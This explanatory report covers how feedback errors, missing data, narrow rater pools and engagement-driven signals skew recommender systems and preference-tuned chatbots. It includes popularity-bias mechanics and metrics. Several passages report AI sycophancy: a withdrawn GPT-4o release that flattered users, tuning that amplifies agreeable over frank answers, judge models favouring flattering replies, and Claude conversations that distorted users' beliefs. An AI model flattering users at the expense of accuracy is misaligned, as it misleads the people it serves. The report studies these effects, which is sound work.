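# How biased or narrow feedback shapes recommenders and fine-tuned language models

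## What do these systems learn from, and how can that feedback mislead them?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the next video, a row of films or the posts at the top of a feed. A chatbot is a language model, a program that writes text, set up to answer whatever its user types. Both learn partly from people's reactions. A music service records which songs its listeners play and skip. A chatbot company collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and pays people to choose the better of two answers to the same question. *Feedback* here means any record of such reactions that a model trains on, whether people stated the reaction (a star rating, a thumbs-up) or the company inferred it from behaviour (a click, a purchase, minutes watched).

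Feedback is plentiful, and for many purposes nothing better exists. It can also be wrong, incomplete, limited to a few people, or a poor sign of what people want. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, newly added to the training, among the likely causes. To understand such a failure, it helps to know what was wrong with the feedback and whether the trained system reproduced the fault or amplified it.

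### Recommenders

A recommender learns from a log of what users did with items. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of the field by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), represents each entry in the log as a triple $(u, i, r)$: a user, an item and a reaction. The system uses the log to learn to predict how a user would react to items the user has not tried. It scores these candidates, sorts them and shows the top $k$, where $k$ might be ten for a row of films. Each showing of an item to a person is an *exposure*, and an item that is never shown cannot get feedback. The system logs what the person does next and later trains on it, which creates a *feedback loop*.

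The designer wants predictions that hold for every pairing of user and item. A service with a million users and 100,000 items has 100 billion pairings, and its log covers a small fraction of them. Training minimises the average error on the logged pairings. If these were a random sample, a low error on them would be good evidence of a low error on all pairings, but the users and the system itself determine which pairings are logged. Clicks add a further difficulty because they record only approval. A missing click may mean that the person disliked the item or never saw it, and a common training procedure treats both cases as dislike.

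Platforms have a commercial reason to tolerate this. They use *engagement* to mean clicks, likes, comments, watch time and similar actions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms have run long experiments in which some users got a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to stay, and the gap lasted for months or years. The usual ranking used many signals besides predicted engagement, so the gap cannot all be attributed to engagement.

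### Chatbots

A language model begins by learning to predict text from an enormous corpus. Its makers then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on data for a particular task or behaviour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard sequence:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. The result usually serves as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
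2. The model writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many such picks to give any answer a score, $r(x, y)$.
4. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Step 3 needs an assumption about how scores relate to picks. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

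$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Each answer's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

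Step 4 does not pursue the score without limit. The training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the reference model, and a number called β sets the weight of that penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it trained on, and without a brake the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The ideal result of this compromise has a short formula:

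$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The tuned model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that rises steeply with the score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The smaller β is, the more the score shifts these probabilities away from the reference model's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes for the same target without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the score in terms of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, then substituted that expression into the Bradley-Terry model, where the rescaling term cancels. The resulting training rule works directly on the compared pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The term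 *preference tuning* covers both methods.

In practice, companies combine several signals. OpenAI's account lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also train on synthetic data they generate from such rules, but that human feedback is still central.

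### Four defects of feedback

The simplest defect is *error*, where the record is wrong. Someone who touches an advert by accident while scrolling is logged as having clicked it. Kaplan and Shtoff (2023), in *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising*, counted a click as accidental if the user came back from the advertiser's page within three seconds. By that rule, 4.17% of all clicks and 6.37% of smartphone clicks were accidental. They had timings for only 13% of clicks and treated the rest as intentional, which lowers the estimate, but some quick returns may come from people who meant to click and disliked the page. Accidental clicks carry little information about the advert. One campaign's click rate was 45.5% higher than another's in the same spot on the same site, but its rate of quick returns was only 6.1% higher.

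Paid raters make mistakes too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers underestimated how often answers contained factual errors, especially when the answers had an assertive tone. This bias is worse than random error, which tends to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, because it teaches a model to sound confident.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) uses an AI model to check for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers. The model judged the human choice wrong in 18.4% of randomly selected cases and in 31.5% of those that an automatic filter had marked as suspicious. But any two of the three AI judges in the study agreed on only 60% to 68% of answer pairs, so a good part of this apparent error must be honest difference of opinion.

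*Incompleteness* means that reactions are missing, usually not at random. People can react only to what a service shows them, so a missing film rating does not always mean dislike. Chen and colleagues call this *exposure bias*. *Selection bias* arises later, when people choose which of the things they have seen to rate.

The classic demonstration of selection bias comes from an internet radio service. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked listeners to rate ten randomly chosen songs and compared the results with ratings the same people had chosen to give. Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. In the survey, 64.85% of listeners agreed that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they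 hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. A system that learns from the voluntary ratings therefore overestimates how much listeners like the songs in the catalogue.

Feedback on chatbots is even sparser, and it can lean negative. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers using a coding assistant and found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. The developers' written messages contained more feedback, though about 7% of turns had a negative tone and only 1% a positive one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages in its data and explains that people often leave once they have what they wanted.

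*Narrowness* concerns who gave the feedback. If a company hires a few dozen raters of similar age and schooling, their picks can be accurate and complete but still not represent anyone else. Collecting more picks from the same people would fill gaps in the data but would not fix this. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares pools of raters using MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts, and finds wide disagreement between the pools on individual items. Few data sets allow this check. The study tried two others, but one had a single participant per conversation, and the other contained averaged scores with no record of who gave them. Thumbs ratings are narrow in another way, because they come only from people who choose to give them.

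*Misalignment* is the hardest defect to see because the data accurately records what people did. Someone may click on an infuriating headline but, on reflection, not want a feed full of them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) took about twenty tweets that each user had seen and re-ranked them by whether the user said they wanted such tweets. The new top ten contained less anger, partisanship and hostility to the other political side than the top ten under engagement ranking. In a study of young adults, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds that followed people's stated preferences differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than a random feed did. People may state preferences that sound respectable, but it is hard to explain such a large gap that way.

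A thumbs-up can mislead in the same way. Sharma and colleagues checked rated conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might be distorting a user's beliefs or taking over decisions that depended on the user's own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when the transcript showed that the user had acted on Claude's judgement, often with signs of regret. But it stayed above average when the user had come to believe something false, presumably because the user had not noticed. We can't tell from the data how the same people would have rated a different answer.

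Two other biases in Chen and colleagues' list involve both incompleteness and misalignment. *Position bias* is people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top of a list, partly because they never look further down (incompleteness) and partly because they trust the ranking and overrate its first entries (misalignment). *Conformity bias* occurs when someone about to give two stars sees an average of four and a half and gives four. This is mainly misalignment, since the rating no longer expresses the person's own judgement, but it also narrows the feedback, because a thousand ratings that follow the first fifty contain far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

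### Merited popularity, popularity bias and narrowing

A product may be popular because it is cheaper or better than its rivals, and a song because it appeals to more people. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) call the resulting skew in the data "natural" in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*. They reviewed 123 papers and found no agreed definition of popularity bias. Some papers use the term for any skewed data set, and some for any emphasis on popular items. Others, including Chen and colleagues, use it to mean that a system recommends popular items more often than their popularity warrants. Klimashevskaia and colleagues object that it can be hard to tell how much exposure popularity warrants, and they would use the term only where the focus on popular items limits the system's value or harms someone involved. Their definition focuses on effects that matter,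 but it is hard to apply before anyone has established the harm. In this report, *popularity bias* means a recommender's tendency to show popular items more than users' interest in them justifies.

Suppose 900 people would enjoy song A and 90 would enjoy song B. If A collects 450 clicks and B collects 45, each has reached half its audience, and the tenfold gap reflects taste. If B collects only 9, it has reached a tenth of its audience, and the system has under-recommended it. *Evolution of Popularity Bias* (2022) bases its measure on this ratio of clicks to true audience size. But a working platform rarely knows the true audience size. Its main evidence about taste is the click log, which its own past recommendations helped shape.

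*Exposure narrowing* is a fall in the range of items or views shown, either to one person or across everyone together. Suppose a service has five songs and five listeners. If each listener hears only one song, and no two hear the same one, each person's range is as narrow as it can be, but all five songs are still played. If all the listeners instead hear the same three songs, each person hears more variety, but two songs are no longer played. So a finding about one kind of narrowing doesn't show whether the other has occurred. The range across everyone can also narrow when obscure items become more popular. In a field test at a North American retailer, which Klimashevskaia and colleagues recount, a recommender raised the sales of niche products, but it raised the sales of popular ones even more, and the overall diversity of sales fell.

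### Measuring concentration

Five measures recur in this literature, and a small example shows what each one measures. Suppose a service has five songs and 100 listeners, each of whom has played one song once. Song A has 40 plays, B has 30, C has 15, D has 10 and E has 5. The service now recommends one song to each listener. The table compares three ways to choose those recommendations.

| | Past plays | Proportional | Concentrated | Even |
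|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs A, B, C, D, E | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 60, 30, 10, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Average popularity | 28.5 | 28.5 | 34.5 | 20 |
| Popularity lift | – | 0% | +21% | −30% |
| Catalogue coverage | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.30 | 2.32 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0 |

*Average recommended popularity* is the mean number of past plays of the recommended songs. For the concentrated recommender it is (60×40 + 30×30 + 10×15)/100 = 34.5. Published formulas differ in how they count a song recommended to several people. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) averages within each person's list, as the table does, so a song counts each time someone gets it. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) gives a version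 that counts each recommended song once. Here that would give (40 + 30 + 15)/3 = 28.3, regardless of how often A appears.

*Popularity lift* is the percentage by which that average exceeds the same average for the songs people had already played, here (34.5 − 28.5)/28.5, or 21%. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses it to measure how much a recommender amplifies the skew already in users' histories. *Catalogue coverage* is the share of songs recommended to at least one person, here three out of five.

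*Entropy* measures how evenly the recommendations are spread across songs. If $p_i$ is song $i$'s share of all recommendations, the entropy is $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$. Raising 2 to that power gives the number of equally common songs that would have the same variety, which is about four for past plays and about two and a half for the concentrated recommender.

The *Gini coefficient* is 0 when all items get equal shares and highest when one item gets everything. That maximum is 0.8 for five songs and approaches 1 as the catalogue grows. To calculate the coefficient for five songs, we multiply the counts, in ascending order, by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, add the results, and divide by five times the total count. For the concentrated recommender, this gives (2×30 + 4×60)/500 = 0.60.

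Average popularity and the Gini coefficient are the most common bias measures in the papers that Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed, but neither shows whether each song goes to the right people. If the proportional recommender gave song A to the five people who had played E, and song E to five of those who had played A, all the figures in its column would stay the same, though ten people would get the wrong song. *User-centered Evaluation* makes this objection with two algorithms that treat users differently but score identically on average popularity, coverage and Gini. Computing the lift for each person, as Schirmer and colleagues' formula does, reveals the swap, because the lift is +700% for the fans of E and −88% for the fans of A who were given E.

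### Reproducing a skew and amplifying it

A system *reproduces* a skew when its output keeps the proportions of the feedback, and *amplifies* it when its output is more skewed than the feedback. In the table, the proportional recommender reproduces the skew and the concentrated one amplifies it. Reproducing a skew can still be unfair or inaccurate. Song E may have only five plays because the service rarely showed it, in which case a recommender that gives it 5% of the exposure continues to show it too little. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a language model should not assert it half the time.

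For chatbots, the relevant proportion is how often the model gives one kind of answer rather than another, and the two formulas above show how either outcome can arise. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give an agreeable answer or a frank one, and raters pick the agreeable answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a score gap of about 0.41. With β = 1, the tuned model gives the agreeable answer 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With β = 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten, so the odds rise to about 58 to 1 and the model gives the agreeable answer 98% of the time, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

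Models that score answers can also amplify bias earlier in the process. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares human preferences with those of reward models and of general-purpose language models acting as judges. People favoured sycophantic answers, which agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, about 50% of the time. Reward models favoured them about as often, but the language-model judges did so roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

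## Why does a recommender favour items that are already popular?

Popularity bias can appear after a single round of training, before the system's own recommendations have affected its data. Part of the bias comes from the log, which has far more feedback on items the service has shown often. The rest comes from how the model turns the log into scores.

### Missing exposures

Suppose a service has 1,000 users and two equally appealing items, A and B. Each item gets clicks from 10% of the users who see it. The service has shown A to 900 users and B to 100, so its log holds 90 clicks on A and 10 on B. A model that ranks items by their clicks scores A nine times higher. Dividing each item's clicks by the number of users who saw it would give 10% for both, but the usual training data records only clicks, in a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, a 1 wherever the user clicked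 and a 0 everywhere else.

Each zero, like any missing click, can mean that the user passed the item over or never saw it, and *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) includes this ambiguity in its definition of the problem. Item A has 910 zeros, 810 of them from people who saw it and passed it over. Item B has 990 zeros, but only 90 are from people who saw it. A model that treats every zero as a refusal estimates A's appeal at 9% and B's at 1%. Among people who saw each item, 10% clicked, so the model's estimate is slightly too low for A and ten times too low for B.

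Librarians have the same problem with ebooks. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) argues that a library cannot assume an unused ebook is unwanted, because readers may never have come across it. New purchases are at the greatest disadvantage because they start with no usage history.

Statisticians call data *missing at random* when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, and *missing not at random* when it does. According to *PUID* (2026), early recommenders were commonly built on the assumption that data are missing at random. Marlin and colleagues tested that assumption on 5,400 radio listeners by comparing volunteered ratings with ratings of randomly chosen songs. The two sets of ratings differed, which showed that the assumption was false for this data.

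A and B are a fairly mild case, because counting exposures would correct the estimate. Counting would not be enough if the service had picked B's 100 viewers because it expected them to like B. The 10% would then be the click rate among likely fans, and B would probably appeal less to everyone else. *PUID* adds that influences missing from the log, such as a person's income or purpose, can affect both what the service shows them and how they react. This is a problem for propensity weighting, a correction that gives more weight to clicks on items the person was unlikely to see.

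The model's scores reproduce the 9-to-1 skew in its log, and ranking amplifies it. If the service has one slot to fill and no other information about its users, it gives the slot to the highest-scoring item, A, every time, so an item with 90% of the clicks gets 100% of the new exposure.

### Position and conformity

Even a complete record of exposures would not show which users saw each item. Suppose A is at the top of the page, B is near the bottom, and 10% of the people who see each item click on it. If half of the people who get B on their page never scroll down to it, B's click rate per exposure will be 5%, and A will still look twice as good.

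*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users of a platform for one-off work shifts were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark a job as a favourite at position 16 than at position 1. The platform had not randomised the order, so some of the gap may be due to better-matched jobs being ranked higher, not to position itself.

Stronger evidence that position affects popularity comes from the fashion retailer Zalando. Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, corrected the retailer's ranking model for position and tested it on live traffic. Customers' interactions spread more evenly across the catalogue, with no loss in engagement or financial results. If the popular items had been ahead only because of their appeal, moving attention away from them should have lowered engagement or financial results.

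People conform to the choices they can see others make. In an experiment with online comments, *Beyond Likes* (2025) found that showing participants their peers' scores made them significantly more likely to choose highly endorsed comments.

The best-known experiment on both effects is Music Lab, a music site that Salganik and colleagues built and described in a 2006 paper. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) recounts that visitors were far more likely to play songs that began on the landing page, largely regardless of quality. According to *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017), total listening was a reliable guide to the songs' quality only when visitors could not see download counts. A recommender trained on logs from visitors who could see the counts would learn a popularity ranking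 that came partly from early luck.

### More updates for popular items

Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a vector, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers. They score a pair by the *dot product*, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. In geometric terms,

$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{q} = \|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{q}\|\cos\theta$$

where $\|\mathbf{u}\|$ and $\|\mathbf{q}\|$ are the lengths of the user's and the item's vectors and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The user's length is the same for every item, so it cannot change the order. An item can therefore rank high because its vector points the same way as the user's or because its vector is long.

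Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them in small steps. The standard method for click data, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), takes a user, an item $i$ that the user clicked and an item $j$ that the user did not click. It then adjusts the vectors to raise

$$\sigma(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{q}_i - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{q}_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, where a click counts as a win over an item the user may never have seen. Each step pulls the clicked item's vector towards the user's and pushes the other item's vector away. In one pass through the log, A gets 90 pulls and B gets 10. If the method draws the losing items at random, it pushes A and B away about equally often.

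Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, worked out that the total pull on an item is roughly its number of clicks times the average vector of the people who clicked it. A popular item has a large and varied audience, so this average is close to the average of all users. A niche item has a small audience with particular tastes, so its average points in a different direction. The vectors of popular items therefore line up along one shared direction, and the more popular an item is, the further along it its vector lies.

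To test this, Liu and colleagues used LightGCN, a common graph model, trained on the MovieLens-1M film ratings. They drew a line from the average vector of the least popular films to that of the most popular. The correlation between a film's position along this line and its popularity was 0.99. Some correlation is inevitable because the popularity counts define the line, but it could have been weaker.

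The shared direction also distorts the users' vectors. If someone mostly likes obscure films but has clicked on two hits, those clicks pull their vector towards the shared direction, which raises the scores of all popular films, including ones they would dislike. The randomly drawn losing items push the vector the other way, because their average also points along the shared direction. Liu and colleagues argue that the user's vector compromises between expressing the person's taste and offsetting popularity, and does neither well.

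Graph models have a further source of bias. They treat clicks as links in a network of users and items, and repeatedly blend each vector with those of its neighbours. Islam (2026) explains in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* that a popular item has many neighbours, so its influence spreads widely. After one blending step, its vector has been mixed into those of all the users who clicked it, and after two, into those of all the other items they clicked. Many users' vectors end up closer to the popular item's, which raises its score for them. LightGCN scales down the contribution of heavily linked items, but only by the square root of their number of links.

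### Longer vectors

A vector can also grow longer just because training moves it often. In *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval*, Atamaniuk (2026) studies this in *two-tower models*, where one network turns the user or search query into a vector and another does the same for the item. The argument concerns models whose training objective depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

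Under such an objective, stretching or shrinking an item's vector does not change the training error. The gradient, which is the direction in which the error rises fastest, therefore has no component along the vector and is perpendicular to it. If the vector $\mathbf{q}$ itself moves by a perpendicular step $\Delta$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|\mathbf{q}+\Delta\|^2 = \|\mathbf{q}\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2$$

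so every step makes the vector longer. Suppose the vectors of A and B both start at length 1, and each click causes one perpendicular step of length 0.1. After 90 steps, A's squared length is 1.9, while after 10 steps B's is 1.1. At the same angle to a user's vector, A now scores 31% higher, although length played no part in the training objective.

Earlier analyses treated the perpendicular gradient as sufficient for this growth. Atamaniuk shows that it is not. Training does not move the item's vector directly. It changes the parameters of the network that produces the vector, and in a deep network this can turn the step to a different angle or mix in steps meant for other items. The proof that the vector moves perpendicularly needs three conditions:

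1. Each item has its own parameters, and these can rescale the step but not rotate it. A plain table with one vector per item satisfies this.
2. The training error depends on the item's vector only through angles.
3. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, multiplies the item's whole gradient by a single positive number. Plain gradient descent does so. Momentum, weight decay and the popular optimiser Adam all remove the guarantee.

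The added length affects recommendations only if the live service ranks items by the raw dot product. Rescaling all item vectors to the same length before ranking removes the effect.

Atamaniuk first checked the geometry on a data set of 7 users and 19 items. When the conditions held, every observed step was perpendicular. With a shared two-layer network, only about 20% of steps came within 10 degrees of perpendicular. Breaking a condition can therefore stop the effect, but these tests don't show that it always does.

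The larger tests used 32 million film ratings from MovieLens and 35 million book ratings from Amazon. In a model that met the conditions, the number of times a film appeared in the training data had a correlation of 0.66 with the length of its vector. The most frequent 1% of films took up 72% of the average user's top 100. When Atamaniuk ranked films with the same trained model but ignored length, their share fell to 29%. For books, the share of the top 1% fell from 60% to 6%. These models were stress tests, not well-tuned recommenders, and the effect depended on how far the vectors had moved in total. With a much smaller learning rate, the steps were still perpendicular, but the correlation was close to zero and the top 1% of items took up about 1% of the recommendations.

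A more realistic model combined a vector for each item with a network that took the item's genre or category as input. In this model, vector length raised the top items' share of the list from 69% to 89% for books, but only from 50% to 51% for films, because the direction of popular films' vectors already gave them half the list. In both data sets, the vectors of frequent items grew more because they received more updates, not larger ones. Atamaniuk also retrained the model with a correction that cancelled the immediate growth from each item's own updates. Accuracy under raw dot-product ranking fell by 17% to 22%, so some of the length helped predict the logged choices, though recommending popular items also raises scores on such tests.

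The theorem does not cover models trained on the raw dot product, and the pattern can be less clear in them. *Closing the Long-Short View Gap in Sequential Recommendation without Cached History* (2026) mapped the item vectors of one such recommender, trained on Taobao shopping data. Their lengths fell in a narrow range, from 0.8 to 1.5, with isolated patches of longer vectors and no clear order by popularity. When the same kind of model scored items by angle, lengths ran from about 1.2 for a cluster of rare items to 2.5 or more for the most popular. We would expect that ordering from the growth argument, but it had no direct effect on the recommendations because this model also ranked items by angle.

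### The leading component

Two years before Atamaniuk's paper, *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analysed the whole table of predicted scores. *Singular value decomposition* rewrites any such table as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight for every user, a weight for every item and an overall strength. *Matrix factorisation*, the basic model, scores each user and item by the dot product of their vectors. If those vectors have length $d$, the table of scores can contain at most $d$ patterns, and the version with the smallest squared error keeps the $d$ strongest.

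Suppose nobody clicked both A and B, and the model has room for only one pattern. Keeping the pattern of the 90 people who clicked A leaves 10 clicks unexplained, while keeping B's leaves 90, so the best-fitting model keeps A's. It then scores B at zero for everyone, including the 10 people who clicked it. A model with room for two patterns would fit both groups exactly.

Lin and colleagues trained matrix factorisation and two graph models on three data sets, and compared the item weights in the strongest pattern with the items' popularity. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, was consistently above 0.98. They concluded that the strongest pattern captures popularity almost completely. That may be too strong, because the most popular items have the most influence on the cosine. In the example, the strongest pattern gives B a weight of zero, yet its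 cosine with the click counts of 90 and 10 is still 0.99.

They traced the amplification to two causes. One is short vectors, which leave less room for the weaker patterns that describe minority tastes. As they shortened the vectors of a model trained on MovieLens, its recommendations shifted towards popular films. The other is the order of learning. A model trained in small steps learns the strongest pattern first, so popularity bias was most severe early in training and then eased. But many weaker patterns were still far from their final strength when training ended, and training for much longer would have taken more computing time and risked overfitting.

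In data from Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of interactions, but matrix factorisation gave them 99.7% of the recommendation slots. More than 63% of the slots went to the top 0.6% of items.

The accompanying proof assumed that popularity follows a power law, a steeply falling curve on which a few items have most of the clicks. Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, extended the proof to any distribution and showed that popularity's match with the strongest pattern can be much weaker when the distribution is different. For example, if A had 55 clicks and B had 45, the cosine in the example would be only 0.77. Popularity may then be spread over several of the strongest patterns. Lin and colleagues' measurements still hold for the data sets they tested, but a service whose clicks are spread more evenly across items would have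 to check its own data.

Lin and colleagues found the same close match with two training objectives other than BPR. BPR therefore cannot be the whole explanation for popularity bias, contrary to Liu and colleagues' claim that the bias is an artifact of BPR. A model with limited capacity reduces its error most by fitting the most common choices first, whichever of these objectives it uses.

### When popularity is a good guide

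People often have good reasons for choosing popular things, so a recommender that favours them might be right. Popularity is useful when a service knows little about someone. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that recommending popular items is a common strategy for new users, and that a few familiar titles can help people trust a list that would otherwise look obscure. In *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems*, Ji, Sun and Zhang (2020) found that MovieLens users who rated few films tended to rate popular ones, while heavy raters followed their own interests. They also found that a simple popularity ranking predicted ratings at least 70% better when it used what was popular at the time instead of all-time totals.

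Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, worked out mathematically when popularity is a good basis for recommending items. To rate an item, a person must first discover it and then decide to rate it. If both steps depend only on whether the person likes the item, then the item with the most positive ratings is also the best one to recommend to everyone. If neither step depends on liking, the average rating is the best guide. In that case, recommending popular items still beats choosing at random, unless discovery varies so much between items that it outweighs the differences in appeal. When discovery depends both on liking and on something else about the item, such as its marketing budget, recommending popular items can work well or badly.

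Cañamares and Castells assigned about 1,000 random songs to about 1,000 paid participants, roughly 100 songs each. The participants played each song and reported whether they liked it and whether they had heard it before. The researchers then built a popularity ranking using only the songs people already knew, as an ordinary service would have to. When they tested the ranking only on known songs, it looked far better than chance. When they tested it on all the assigned songs, its first choice was slightly worse than a random one. Ranking by average rating did better than ranking by popularity, though not very well.

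A further test kept people's tastes the same but simulated them discovering music based only on how much they would like it, and popularity became a good guide again. So the problem was how people had come across the music. For a service that logs clicks, the nearest equivalent of the average rating is clicks per exposure, which is equal for A and B.

Following popularity can even improve what people choose, if enough of them judge quality for themselves. Nematzadeh and colleagues simulated a market in which every item has a fixed quality between 0 and 1. Some choices follow quality, and the rest follow the popularity ranking. The average quality of the chosen items is about 0.67 when all choices follow quality and about 0.5 when all follow popularity. Average quality was highest when about 40% of choices followed popularity and the chance of picking an item was inversely proportional to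 its rank, so that the second item was half as likely to be picked as the first. The other 60% of choices kept adding information about quality to the ranking. When the popularity-based choices were more concentrated on the top few items, early luck determined which items became popular, and average quality fell.

In *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a model in which people can pick out the best item only from a small random selection. When users made a little effort to do this and popularity was used carefully, the popularity ranking came to match the quality ranking exactly. Good items could fail to rise if popularity was used carelessly.

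How well a recommender serves people also depends on why they choose popular items. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) models users who cannot judge an item, such as a video, until they have tried it, and who take its popularity as a sign of quality. A recommender that treats their choices as evidence of quality significantly harms them. If people value popularity for its own sake, perhaps because they want to talk about a series with friends, the same recommender can serve them reasonably well.

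## Does retraining on its own effects narrow what people see?

Services retrain their recommenders regularly, and much of the new data consists of reactions to items the recommender itself chose. In simulations, retraining on such data usually concentrates users' collective attention on fewer items, though the size of the effect varies widely between algorithms. Experiments on real platforms have had mixed results, and none of those described below isolates the effect of retraining.

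### One round of the loop

In each round of the feedback loop, the service shows users the items its model scores highest. Users react to some of them, and the service logs the reactions and trains a new model on the updated log.

*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment on the film site MovieLens in which recommendations raised consumption more than exposure alone did. A click on a recommended film therefore reflects both the user's taste and the effect of the recommendation, and the log does not separate the two.

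Items A and B from the previous section have 90 and 10 clicks in the log, although each gets clicks from 10% of the people who see it. Suppose the service has 1,000 exposures to give out in each round. If it divides them in proportion to clicks, A gets 900 and B gets 100. They collect 90 and 10 new clicks, and the split stays at 90 to 10 however often the service retrains, apart from small random changes that favor neither item. The service never corrects the skew, even though the items' equal click rates justify equal exposure.

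If exposure is instead proportional to the square of the clicks, the ratio becomes 8,100 to 100, or 81 to 1, and it grows from there:

| B's share of exposure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to clicks | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Clicks squared, all clicks kept | 1.2% | 0.35% | 0.16% |
| Clicks squared, only the latest round kept | 1.2% | 0.015% | 0.000002% |

Squaring represents any rule that gives the leading item more than its share of the clicks. Ranking the items to fill a single slot, as in the previous section, is the extreme case.

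Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, give a more general condition. Suppose the log holds $N$ interactions with an average popularity of $\bar{P}$, and the recommended items are more popular than that by $\theta$ on average. Once users have accepted $K$ recommendations, the average for the whole log is

$$\bar{P}_{\text{new}} = \bar{P} + \frac{K\theta}{N+K}$$

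If $\theta$ is zero, the average stays the same. If $\theta$ is positive, the next model starts from a more skewed log. In the five-song example from the first section, past plays had an average popularity of 28.5 and the concentrated recommender's choices had 34.5, so $\theta$ is 6. If all 100 listeners play the song they get, the average rises to 28.5 + (100×6)/200 = 31.5, with popularity still measured by the old play counts. Song A's share of all plays rises from 40% to 50%, while the combined share of songs D and E drops from 15% to 7.5%. By the same formula, a service with a long history changes slowly, while one that trains only on recent data changes fast.

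### Early simulations

Only the companies that run platforms can observe the whole feedback loop, as Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo point out in *The urban impact of AI* (2026). Most research on it therefore uses simulated users.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and compared several recommenders with an ideal one based on exactly what each user would enjoy. When a recommender trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. When it retrained after every round, their choices kept growing more alike, and the users enjoyed them no more.

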